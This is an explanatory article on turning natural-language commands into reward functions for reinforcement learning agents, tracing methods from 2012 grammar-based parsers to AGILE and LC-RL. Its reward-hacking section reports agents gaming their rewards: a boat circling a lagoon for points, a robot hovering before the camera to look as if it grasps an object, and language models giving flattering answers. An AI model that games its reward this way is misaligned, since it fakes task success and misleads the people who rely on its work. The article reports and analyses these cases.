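# Turning natural-language instructions into reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

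## Rewards, instructions and the costs of connecting them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, robots that walk and, more recently, language models. Someone must first decide what earns reward. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward, but a household robot has no score, so an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action.

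People usually say what they want in words, such as "move the cup to the bathroom", rather than numbers. Work on turning instructions into reward functions aims to derive a usable reward from such a sentence without hand-writing a new formula for every task. In the 2010s researchers began with parsers that translated commands into logical symbols, then trained neural networks on human descriptions of behaviour. Researchers now use large language models to judge an agent's behaviour or to write its reward function as a program. An instruction here is a sentence that says what an agent should do, achieve or avoid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates language that is part of the task from language that only helps an agent learn it. By that test "avoid the scorpion" is an instruction, while "scorpions are fast"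 is a fact that can help the agent learn to follow it.

### The task as a decision process

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum

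G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019), the source of the cup instruction, uses simulated houses divided into grids. The state records the agent's square, the direction it faces and where the cup is. The agent can step forward, turn left, turn right, or interact, which picks up an object within a metre or drops the one in hand. It has 30 steps to complete the task. Success gives a reward of 10, and only the discount factor, γ = 0.99, makes a faster delivery worth more. A delivery after 10 steps is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, about 9.0, and one after 25 steps is worth about 7.8.

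The reward function R(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, so R(s, a, l) adds the instruction, l, as a third argument. When l is "move the cup to the bathroom", the function returns 10 for the action that puts the cup down in the bathroom and 0 for everything else. The same action in the same state returns 0 when l is "move the cup to the bed". Once l is fixed, R is an ordinary reward function that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. The hard part is grounding, which means connecting "cup" and "bathroom" to the objects and places in a particular house. Even in these simple simulations, grounding could fail for lack of information. One house had two beds, and the agent had no way to ask which one the speaker meant.

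Fu and colleagues argue that a reward is often simpler than a policy π(a | s, l) that maps the instruction straight to actions. "Go to the fruit bowl" requires a different route in every house, but a fruit-bowl detector can serve as the reward in all of them. Sutton and Barto similarly advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how. The experiment by Fu and colleagues supports their argument. A network that learned to copy the best actions succeeded on 40.3% of its training tasks and 8.5% of tasks in unfamiliar houses, while a network fitted directly to the true rewards led to 65.7% success in unfamiliar houses. However, the 65.7% figure depends on an exact planner with a full map of each new house. A reward does not specify how to move, so the agent needs planning or training in every new place, and Fu and colleagues concede that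 time or safety may rule that out.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A reward of 10 on delivery and nothing earlier is sparse. It matches the instruction well but is hard to learn from, because an agent that starts with random actions almost never carries a cup into a bathroom. When Fu and colleagues replaced the exact planner with DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, success with the network fitted to the true rewards fell to between 7.5% and 9.2%. A dense reward also gives credit for progress, such as each step that brings the agent nearer to the cup. With such a term added, DQN succeeded on 54.7% to 58.9% of tasks. However, the researchers computed that term from the optimal solution, which a robot in an unmapped house would not have.

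Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but careless shaping changes the task. Suppose a designer adds 1 point for each time the agent picks up the cup. An agent standing next to the cup can spend all 30 steps picking it up and dropping it, for a discounted return of about 13.1. If it carries the cup straight to the bathroom and arrives after 20 steps, it gets about 9.2, so delivering the cup promptly is no longer the best policy.

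Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a function φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Let the potential φ be 1 while the agent holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup now gives a reward of 0.99. Dropping it one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two rewards sum to zero. The same cancellation happens along any trajectory, because each intermediate state's potential is added to the return on arrival and subtracted on departure, at the same discount. If the final state has potential zero, only −φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy that starts there, so the best policy does not change.

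In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) goes through the proof using action values. Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q*(s, a) − φ(s), and since φ(s) does not depend on a, the ranking of the actions stays the same. The proof also suggests the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, which Fu and colleagues used.

The 1999 result also shows that any other addition to the reward, except one that only rescales it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Klassen quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics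 relied on direct shaping terms, which do not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

The best-known failure of this sort occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent to play the game, assuming that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy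 from racing to circling because it was not potential-based.

Reward misspecification is a difference between what a reward function rewards and what its designer wanted. In this case, the function gave points for targets, but the designer wanted the agent to finish the race. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward through such a difference, as the circling did. Misspecification can exist without hacking, since a weak learner may never find the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm can find a solution that a poorer one would have missed.

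Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call the reward in use the proxy and the one the author really wants the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that a gain by the proxy can be a loss in truth. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that pays only for the attic prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together, which is backwards. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom and leaves out the kitchen never reverses a true preference. So omissions can be harmless, but not often. Once the agent may also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank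 all policies alike or one of them ranks none.

By that standard nearly every practical reward is hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones will cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test, which compares the agent with a base policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy earns. The boat race fits this definition, because hitting targets goes with making progress among people who race around the course, but in the lagoon a boat can hit targets without making progress.

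A similar problem can occur in the cup task. Fu and colleagues found that their learned reward functions often gave the agent reward for reaching the destination without putting the object down. An agent trained on such a function can get the reward by standing in the bathroom, still holding the cup. The instruction was clear to any human reader, and the error arose when it was converted into a reward.

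Such failures have persisted despite better tools. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the walking and crawling rewards supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies scored comparably by hopping backwards or rocking in place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces long-winded and flattering answers from language models to the same cause.

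Engineers mostly deal with these difficulties by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they adjusted weights or features until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

### Learning the reward from people

It is often easier to recognise good behaviour than to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r̂ is the estimated reward and Σr̂(σ) its sum over clip σ, then the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

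P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) / [exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) + exp(Σr̂(σ₂))].

If two clips have equal reward sums, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose sum is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' scores to predict who wins. Training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices by adjusting r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, and the agent then learns using r̂ as its reward. Only differences between clips of equal length matter, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and the researchers had to fix the scale themselves.

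Language enters this procedure only through the raters, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and judged for themselves which behavior matched it. The resulting reward function does not take the instruction l as an argument, so it covers only one task, and another instruction needs another round of comparisons. The reward can also reproduce the raters' mistakes. One agent in the study was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

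Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this problem for Markov decision processes. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them, such as the maximum-entropy principle that Fu and colleagues adopted.

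### What a reward costs

Each of these routes needs a resource that is hard to obtain, and they differ mainly in which one. The oldest of these resources is the human label, which pairs language with behaviour, a goal state or a judgement. The raters in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per comparison, but each task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is practical for a single backflip but much less so for every sentence a household might say to a robot.

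A pretrained language model, or a vision-language model, which relates images or video to text, can replace the rater. Each score then requires a query to the model, so scoring every step of a million-step training run would take a million queries. Having a language model write the reward function as code avoids this, because the code can score each step without another query.

Finding out how well a written reward function works requires training an agent on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model proposes reward programs and revises them after seeing the results, on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The model wrote eight candidates, and each needed its own training run of a million steps. A full search in the same work took 40 training runs. The best candidate produced an agent that pressed the button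 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did, although all eight had passed the checks made before training.

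## 2012–2018: parsing commands into symbolic reward functions

Early researchers avoided most of these problems by working in small simulated houses. A planner with a full map could compute the best policy directly, without long training runs, so almost all the difficulty was in interpreting the language.

Roboticists already had parsers for commands, but these produced actions rather than reward functions. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* (2012) describes one that translates English route directions into Robot Control Language, a small programming language for robots. It was trained on English commands that people had annotated with the matching robot commands. The parser could handle an unfamiliar map, but the speaker still had to describe the route.

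*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) argued for translating commands into rewards rather than lists of steps, because steps written for one house may not work in another. "Three squares north, two squares east" also fails if a door locks on the way, or if the robot moves by turning and driving forward instead of by compass direction. A reward for being in the green room remains correct in both cases. The paper also showed that a model trained with one set of robot actions could direct a robot with a different set.

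### A first attempt with six sentences

This line of work began with *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012), which used Cleanup World, a simulated grid of coloured rooms in which an agent pushes toys through open doorways. Most later work in this line also used Cleanup World. The program stores each state as a list of objects with properties such as colour and position. It also has predicates, which are functions that return true or false about those objects. For example, toyIn(t, r) is true when toy t is in room r.

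The planned system had three parts. A parser would turn the sentence into a logical form, inverse reinforcement learning would infer from a demonstration which predicates the demonstrator wanted to make true, and a third part would match the logical form to those predicates and store the result as a reusable task. The researchers had not finished this system, so they tested a simpler one that ignored word order.

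The simpler version assumes that a demonstrator usually, but not always, picks good actions. If Q(s, a) is again the best expected return after action a in state s, the demonstrator chooses a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities along a demonstration shows how well each candidate reward explains it. The program then estimates how often each word accompanies each reward. It scores a new command by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

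Babeş-Vroman and colleagues trained their program on three sentences about taking a star to the green room and three about going there without it. Given "Go to green room", the program favoured the correct reward by nearly 500 to 1. Given "Go with the star to green", it favoured going to the room without the star by about 25 to 1, because it gave too much weight to the word "go". The researchers had also picked the six sentences by hand and simplified them, so they were easier than real instructions. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a dissertation on the method, reports that about a third of the instructions from crowd workers were badly malformed or inappropriate.

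### Translating English into a reward

*Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) treats the problem as translation between English and a language of predicates. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a house to explain the model. The house has a red, a green and a blue room and contains a yellow chair and a blue chair.

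A designer first writes a list of lifted tasks, which are reward functions with blanks in place of particular objects. One of them covers taking any movable object, or "block", to any room:

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true in s′, and 0 otherwise.

Here ?o and ?r are blanks for an object and a room. Two chairs and three rooms give six ways to fill them. The command "take the yellow chair to the red room" supplies the constraints isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r), which leave only one of the six. The constraints specify properties instead of particular rooms, so the same translation works in a house with a different layout. A model that had learned "the blue room" as room 1 would fail if someone swapped the blue and green rooms.

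The program next writes the task and its constraints as a string of words:

blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room

This string is the "foreign" sentence for IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model that Brown and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. The model learns how likely each word is to translate into each word of the other language, and how likely each position in one sentence is to match each position in the other. It can learn both from paired sentences without anyone marking which words match.

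To interpret a command e in a starting state s, the system computes the probability of each fully specified task t:

Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σ_l Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ_c Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c).

The sums run over lifted tasks l and sets of constraints c. The last factor comes from the translation model. The others are uniform over what is possible in the house, so moving a purple bag, for example, has zero probability in a house without one. The planner then finds a policy for the most probable task.

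Each training command is paired with a demonstration, so nobody has to write its predicate string by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning computes how probable the demonstrated actions would be under each candidate reward. For example, if the agent walks around a chair to push it into the red room, that detour would be improbable under a reward that only requires the agent to be in the red room. The program pairs the command with every candidate string and uses the probabilities to weight each pair in training. Inverse reinforcement learning is limited here to rewards that the designer's tasks allow, but it still often took more computing time than anything else in the experiments, according to the notes to the project's code, jmacglashan's *commandsToTasks*.

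The same notes report an accuracy of about 85% on the crowdsourced commands. This was measured on the commands used in training, so it doesn't show how well the model handles new sentences.

Demonstrating a task by steering a robot by hand also takes time and skill. In their paper on reward and punishment, MacGlashan and colleagues replaced demonstrations with a trainer who watches the agent and approves or disapproves of its actions. They assumed that the trainer gives no feedback 70% of the time and misjudges one action in ten. Under those assumptions, approval follows a correct action with probability 0.27 and an incorrect one with probability 0.03. If an action is correct for one task and incorrect for another, each approval therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the first task by nine.

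One of the researchers trained an agent this way with seven commands. The agent interpreted four correctly without feedback, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The other three successes were easier than they look, because each house contained only one object to move.

### Commands at different levels of detail

People sometimes ask for a small movement instead of stating a goal. A forklift instructor may say "Grab a pallet" and "Tilt back a little bit" within the same half minute. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) therefore used a neural network to infer both the reward function and the level of detail of a command. Cleanup World now had three levels: single steps on the grid, moves between rooms and doors, and moves between rooms. Each level had its own reward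 functions and its own, simpler map for planning.

Crowd workers watched videos of ten tasks and wrote a command for each at a prescribed level, producing 3,047 usable commands. The researchers knew which task each video showed, so every command was paired with its correct reward function and level, and training needed no inverse reinforcement learning.

A recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order, chose the correct reward function for 80% of commands, compared with 36% for a network that ignored word order and 27% for IBM Model 2. This version of IBM Model 2 lacked the task and behaviour models that MacGlashan and colleagues had combined with it, so their full system would probably have scored higher.

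Knowing the level also saved planning time. In an enlarged grid, the robot was ready to move within a second on 90% of tasks, while an ordinary planner took more than 20 seconds on half of them.

Some of the remaining errors came from workers using direction words differently. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers called that direction "north" because it was straight ahead from the robot's point of view. The network classified 31% of the commands for a step north as commands to go south.

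The network chose from a fixed list of complete reward functions, so it could never produce a combination missing from its training data. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) describes networks that choose the predicate and its argument separately. The longer account, *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017), explains that the aim is for a robot trained to take silverware to the kitchen to be able to take it to the dining room too, if it has learned about that room from other commands. Choosing the parts separately also leaves less to learn, especially in larger environments. With ten objects and ten rooms, the network has to learn only 20 names instead of 100 possible deliveries.

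Reward functions are a poor fit for step-by-step commands such as "up three, down two," because each sequence of steps would need its own function. The networks in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* therefore produce actions for these commands and reward functions for commands that state a goal.

### Learning from a start state and an end state

Training the 2017 networks required the correct reward function for every command, while the method of MacGlashan and colleagues required planning to interpret each demonstration. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues removed both requirements in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (2018). Their training data contained only commands and the states before and after the robot carried out each one.

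They represented goals in lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The expression λy.chair(y) stands for a function that takes an object y and returns true if y is a chair. To build such expressions from sentences, they used a combinatory categorial grammar. This kind of grammar gives each word a meaning and a category that determines which neighbours it can combine with. "Red" combines with a noun to its right, "the" turns the result into a particular object, and "go to" takes that object and completes the command. "Go to the red chair" builds up as follows:

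| Words | Logical form |
|---|---|
| chair | λy.chair(y) |
| red chair | λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y) |
| the red chair | the(λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y)) |
| go to the red chair | near(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y))) |

The symbol ∧ means "and". The last expression is true in every state in which the agent is near the red chair. Call that set of states G. The reward function is then

R(s, a) = 1 if s is in G, and 0 otherwise,

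which any standard planner can use. The program decides what "the red chair" refers to in the starting state, when the speaker gives the command. Superlatives work in the same way, so "the biggest room" means the room that was biggest at the start.

The parser starts with a small dictionary of words such as "chair", "red" and "go to", whose meanings the researchers wrote by hand. When it meets an unknown word in training, it tries out the kinds of meaning already in the dictionary and keeps those that lead to a valid parse. For a parse y, a start state Sᵢ and an end state S_f, the validation test is

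V = 1 if y is false in Sᵢ and true in S_f, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot begins in another room and ends up beside the red chair, the expression above passes. An expression about a blue chair across the house fails, because it is false in the end state. Training then adjusts the parser's weights to favour parses that pass for every pair of states supplied with the command. Checking a parse only requires evaluating a logical expression twice, with no planning.

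Williams and colleagues compared their method with a version that ran a planner to check each candidate parse, as earlier parser training had done. Training on 50 commands took 87 seconds with their method and 6.7 hours with the planning version, using a ten-step horizon. The resulting parsers performed about equally well on 20 test commands.

The test can also accept a wrong parse. If the red chair is in a red room, a robot that goes to the chair also enters the room, so "be in the red room" passes too. Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017), in a workshop version of *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, identified this as a likely source of errors. More examples help, because a second pair of states with the red chair in a blue room would rule out the wrong parse.

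For the 2018 version, crowd workers saw three pairs of states that showed the same task in different layouts and wrote one command that fit all three. This produced 2,211 commands for 23 tasks. The researchers discarded 174, many of them from workers who had apparently looked at only one pair. They used 1,619 of the remaining 2,037 for training and 418 for testing.

With three pairs of states per training command, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision, the share of the parser's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of commands it answers correctly. The score fell to 0.75 with two pairs and 0.71 with one. When the researchers left the faulty commands in, it was 0.64, partly because the test set then contained faulty commands too. The 0.82 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had no correct logical forms to compare with and marked the answers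 using the validation test. A wrong reading that happened to fit all three pairs would count as correct.

In a smaller test with a real robot, the researchers trained the parser on six sentences and six pairs of states for two tasks, going to the green room and moving next to the block. The robot also obeyed "go to the blue room", which was not among the training tasks. The hand-written dictionary already linked "blue" to the colour, so the parser only had to learn that "blue" could be used like "green".

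When told to "get to the right of the block", the robot pushed the block aside until the robot was on its right, although the researchers had expected it to drive around the block. The parse was reasonable, and the plan was the most efficient one for the resulting reward. However, a person who gives this command assumes that the block will stay where it is, and the reward function did not include that assumption.

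### Someone has to write the predicates

A reward that depends only on the final state cannot express "walk carefully along the river", which describes how the robot gets there. Williams and colleagues considered logical forms that describe events, but a reward based on them would depend on the history as well as the present state, which would make planning harder.

The need for labelled commands was easier to reduce. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) revisited Cleanup World with a pretrained language model. An earlier dataset paired 3,382 commands with 39 different formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. The new method could work from one description of each formula, or from ten descriptions covering the six basic predicates and the four ways of combining them.

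Someone still had to define those six predicates in advance, and the other systems had the same limitation. MacGlashan and colleagues relied on a designer to list the kinds of task, and *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* assumes that the full set of possible rewards is known in advance. The parser of Williams and colleagues could combine predicates in new ways, but it had only four spatial relations (in, near, to the left of and to the right of) and could compare objects only by size. Such systems cannot translate a command to put the cup somewhere safe until an engineer writes a test for "safe".

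A predicate also needs accurate information about the world. In the robot test, a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the block, so the program didn't have to recognise the block in a camera image. Fu and colleagues later trained a neural network to compute the reward from images instead. Eventually, language models began to write the predicates as code.

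## 2018–2019: learning rewards from goal examples and demonstrations

An engineer who cannot write a test for "safe" can still give examples of cups in safe places. Two research groups used this idea to replace hand-written predicates with a language-conditioned reward model, a neural network that takes an instruction and an image of the environment and returns a reward. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues trained theirs on images of completed tasks, while Fu and colleagues used demonstrations. MacGlashan and colleagues had also learned from demonstrations, but their program could only choose among the task types a designer had listed.

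### AGILE: recognising a finished task

Bahdanau and colleagues called their method Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples, or AGILE. They tested it on a five-by-five grid where an agent moves around, picking up and dropping circular, triangular and square blocks in three colours. For an instruction that means "put a red circle above a blue square", the training data contain pictures of grids where a red circle is already above a blue square, so nobody has to demonstrate how to put it there.

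Two networks train at the same time. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, takes an instruction c and a state s and outputs D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that s satisfies c. Its positive examples come from a fixed dataset 𝒟 of instructions paired with goal states g. Its negative examples come from a buffer ℬ of states that the agent has recently visited, along with the instruction it was following at the time. Training minimises the loss

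L = E₍c,s₎∼ℬ[−log(1 − D(c, s))] + E₍c,g₎∼𝒟[−log D(c, g)],

where E stands for an average. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a state, the loss is about 0.1 when the state comes from the dataset and about 2.3 when it comes from the agent. Training therefore pushes the output up for the dataset's goal states and down for the agent's states. At each step the agent receives

r = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

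Early in training, the agent can collect reward in states that only roughly resemble a goal. Those states then enter the buffer as negative examples, and the discriminator has to become more exact. The scheme comes from Ho and Ermon's 2016 generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL compares an agent's states and actions with an expert's on a single task, while AGILE compares only states. Because AGILE's discriminator also reads the instruction, one network can cover many tasks.

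The negative labels become less accurate as the agent improves. When the agent correctly puts a red circle above a blue square, that state still goes into the buffer as a failure. If a goal state appears equally often among the positive and negative examples, the loss is lowest when D is exactly 0.5, so the agent no longer gets any reward for reaching that state and the policy gets worse.

Bahdanau and colleagues corrected this with a filter. They ranked the agent's states by the discriminator's output, discarded the highest as probable successes, and used only the remaining share ρ as negative examples. The best value of ρ was 25%, so the discriminator trained on the quarter of states that looked least like goals. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. If ρ is too small, the filter also discards near misses,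 which are the most informative failures. They recommend tuning ρ for each task, which is difficult without an independent way to measure success.

For their main experiment, the researchers also programmed the true reward, so they could measure how often AGILE succeeded. AGILE succeeded on 99.5% of episodes, and the best agent trained on the true reward succeeded on 99.9%. That agent was also trained to predict upcoming rewards. Without this additional objective, an agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE. The researchers suspect that the discriminator's early mistakes helped AGILE. During the first 20 million steps, the discriminator's false-positive rate was 20% to 50%, so the agent was often rewarded for states that were not yet correct, much as it would be with a shaping reward.

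The researchers had arbitrarily defined "above" as the square immediately above, not anywhere higher on the grid, and the discriminator learned this narrower meaning from the example goal states. It also handled new combinations of familiar words. When the researchers withheld 10% of the 990 possible instructions from training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest.

However, AGILE needed a lot of examples. With 8,000 pairs of instructions and goal states, the agent reached 60% success. The best results required more than 100,000 pairs, and success peaked at about 130,000, or roughly 130 for each possible instruction. Each of these training runs lasted 500 million steps, but produced a single policy for all the instructions.

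In another experiment, the researchers deliberately wrote no reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake", in any position and orientation. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final states, of which the discriminator saw 100,000. The researchers trained ten pairs of networks, chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own discriminator, and judged 200 of its episodes by eye. The agent made the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks on the grid but only 24% with eight, when blocks of another colour got in its way.

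In this experiment, a program generated the goal pictures, so someone still had to define each shape in code. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that people could label pictures instead.

### Better ways to handle the agent's successes

AGILE's filter relies on the discriminator to identify the examples that would mislead it. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed a more principled correction, which treats the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. If the successes resemble the expert's examples, then

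(1 − η)L_failures = L_agent − ηL_expert,

where each L is the average loss from labelling that group of states as failures. The right-hand side uses only data that the researchers have, so they can estimate the loss on the real failures without finding out which states those are. They do need a value for η. Xu and Denil tested the method on robot manipulation without instructions, where it did much better than GAIL.

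Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the wrong labels hurt performance. They used BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". A policy that copied demonstrations needed 125,000 of them to succeed more than 99% of the time on this kind of task. With about 2,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 67.3% of the time, and a version of GAIL only 52.3%. The researchers then used the true reward only to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, and GAIL's success rate rose to 99.5%.

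They also found a remedy that works without the true reward, which was to pair each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction, chosen at random. An episode that ends at the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", so the negative label is now correct. Together with a second discriminator that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations, this gave 98.9% success from the same 2,000 demonstrations. Because the remedy requires many instructions, it is one advantage of learning a reward for a whole language instead of a single task.

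### LC-RL: inferring the reward from demonstrations

Fu and colleagues called their method language-conditioned reward learning, or LC-RL. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which, as Luketina and colleagues point out, is an option when full demonstrations are available and not just goals. Like the 2012 program of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, LC-RL allows for a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes. If the outcome of every action is certain, a trajectory τ has probability

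p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z,

where r(τ) is its return and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Training adjusts the weights θ of the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable. Raising the reward of every trajectory equally would not help, because Z would rise by the same factor. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

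∇_θ E[log p(τ)] = Σ₍s,a₎ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇_θ r_θ(s, a).

Here ρ_demo(s, a) measures how often the demonstrations include action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) measures how often the best policy for the current reward does. Training raises the reward for actions the demonstrator takes more often than that policy and lowers it for actions the policy takes more often. Suppose all ten demonstrations put the cup down in the bathroom, while the policy puts it down in the bathroom 40% of the time and in the hallway 60% of the time. The difference is +0.6 for the bathroom and −0.6 for the hallway, so the next update raises the reward for putting the cup down in the bathroom and lowers it for the hallway. The updates stop when the policy's frequencies match those in the demonstrations.

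The "best" policy in this calculation also gets a bonus for varying its actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting rule, which replaces the usual maximum over actions with a softer one:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)),  π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

If two actions are each worth 5, an ordinary planner assigns the state a value of 5, while this rule assigns it 5 + log 2, or about 5.7. Every action keeps some probability, which allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

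Each update requires solving a planning problem. The program picks a training task, computes the best policy for the current reward in that house and how often that policy visits each state, then adjusts the network. Fu and colleagues made this practical by training in simulated houses for which they had full maps. The finished reward network doesn't need a map, because its only inputs are the instruction, the agent's action and four small images of the surroundings, one for each compass direction.

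The simulator had already labelled every pixel in these images with one of 61 classes, which made the task easier. The network had to learn which label the word "cup" referred to and what the agent should do with the object, but it did not have to recognise a cup.

The dataset contained 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. They tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in unfamiliar houses. A program produced the training demonstrations by planning with the true reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed.

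| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | Unfamiliar houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE, with DQN | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL, with exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL, with exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network fitted to true rewards, with exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| LC-RL, with DQN and shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
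| LC-RL, with DQN only | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

AGILE had to learn by trial and error with DQN while the higher-scoring methods used an exact planner, so its low scores are not a fair measure of its reward model. GAIL with the same planner is a closer comparison, and it matched LC-RL on the training tasks but fell behind in unfamiliar houses. Fu and colleagues expected this, because a discriminator only has to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and what distinguishes them in one house may not describe the task in another.

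The network fitted to the true rewards still failed on about a third of the tasks in unfamiliar houses, so some failures came from applying words to new rooms rather than from inferring the reward. LC-RL had only demonstrations to learn from, which lowered its success rate by a further 29 percentage points.

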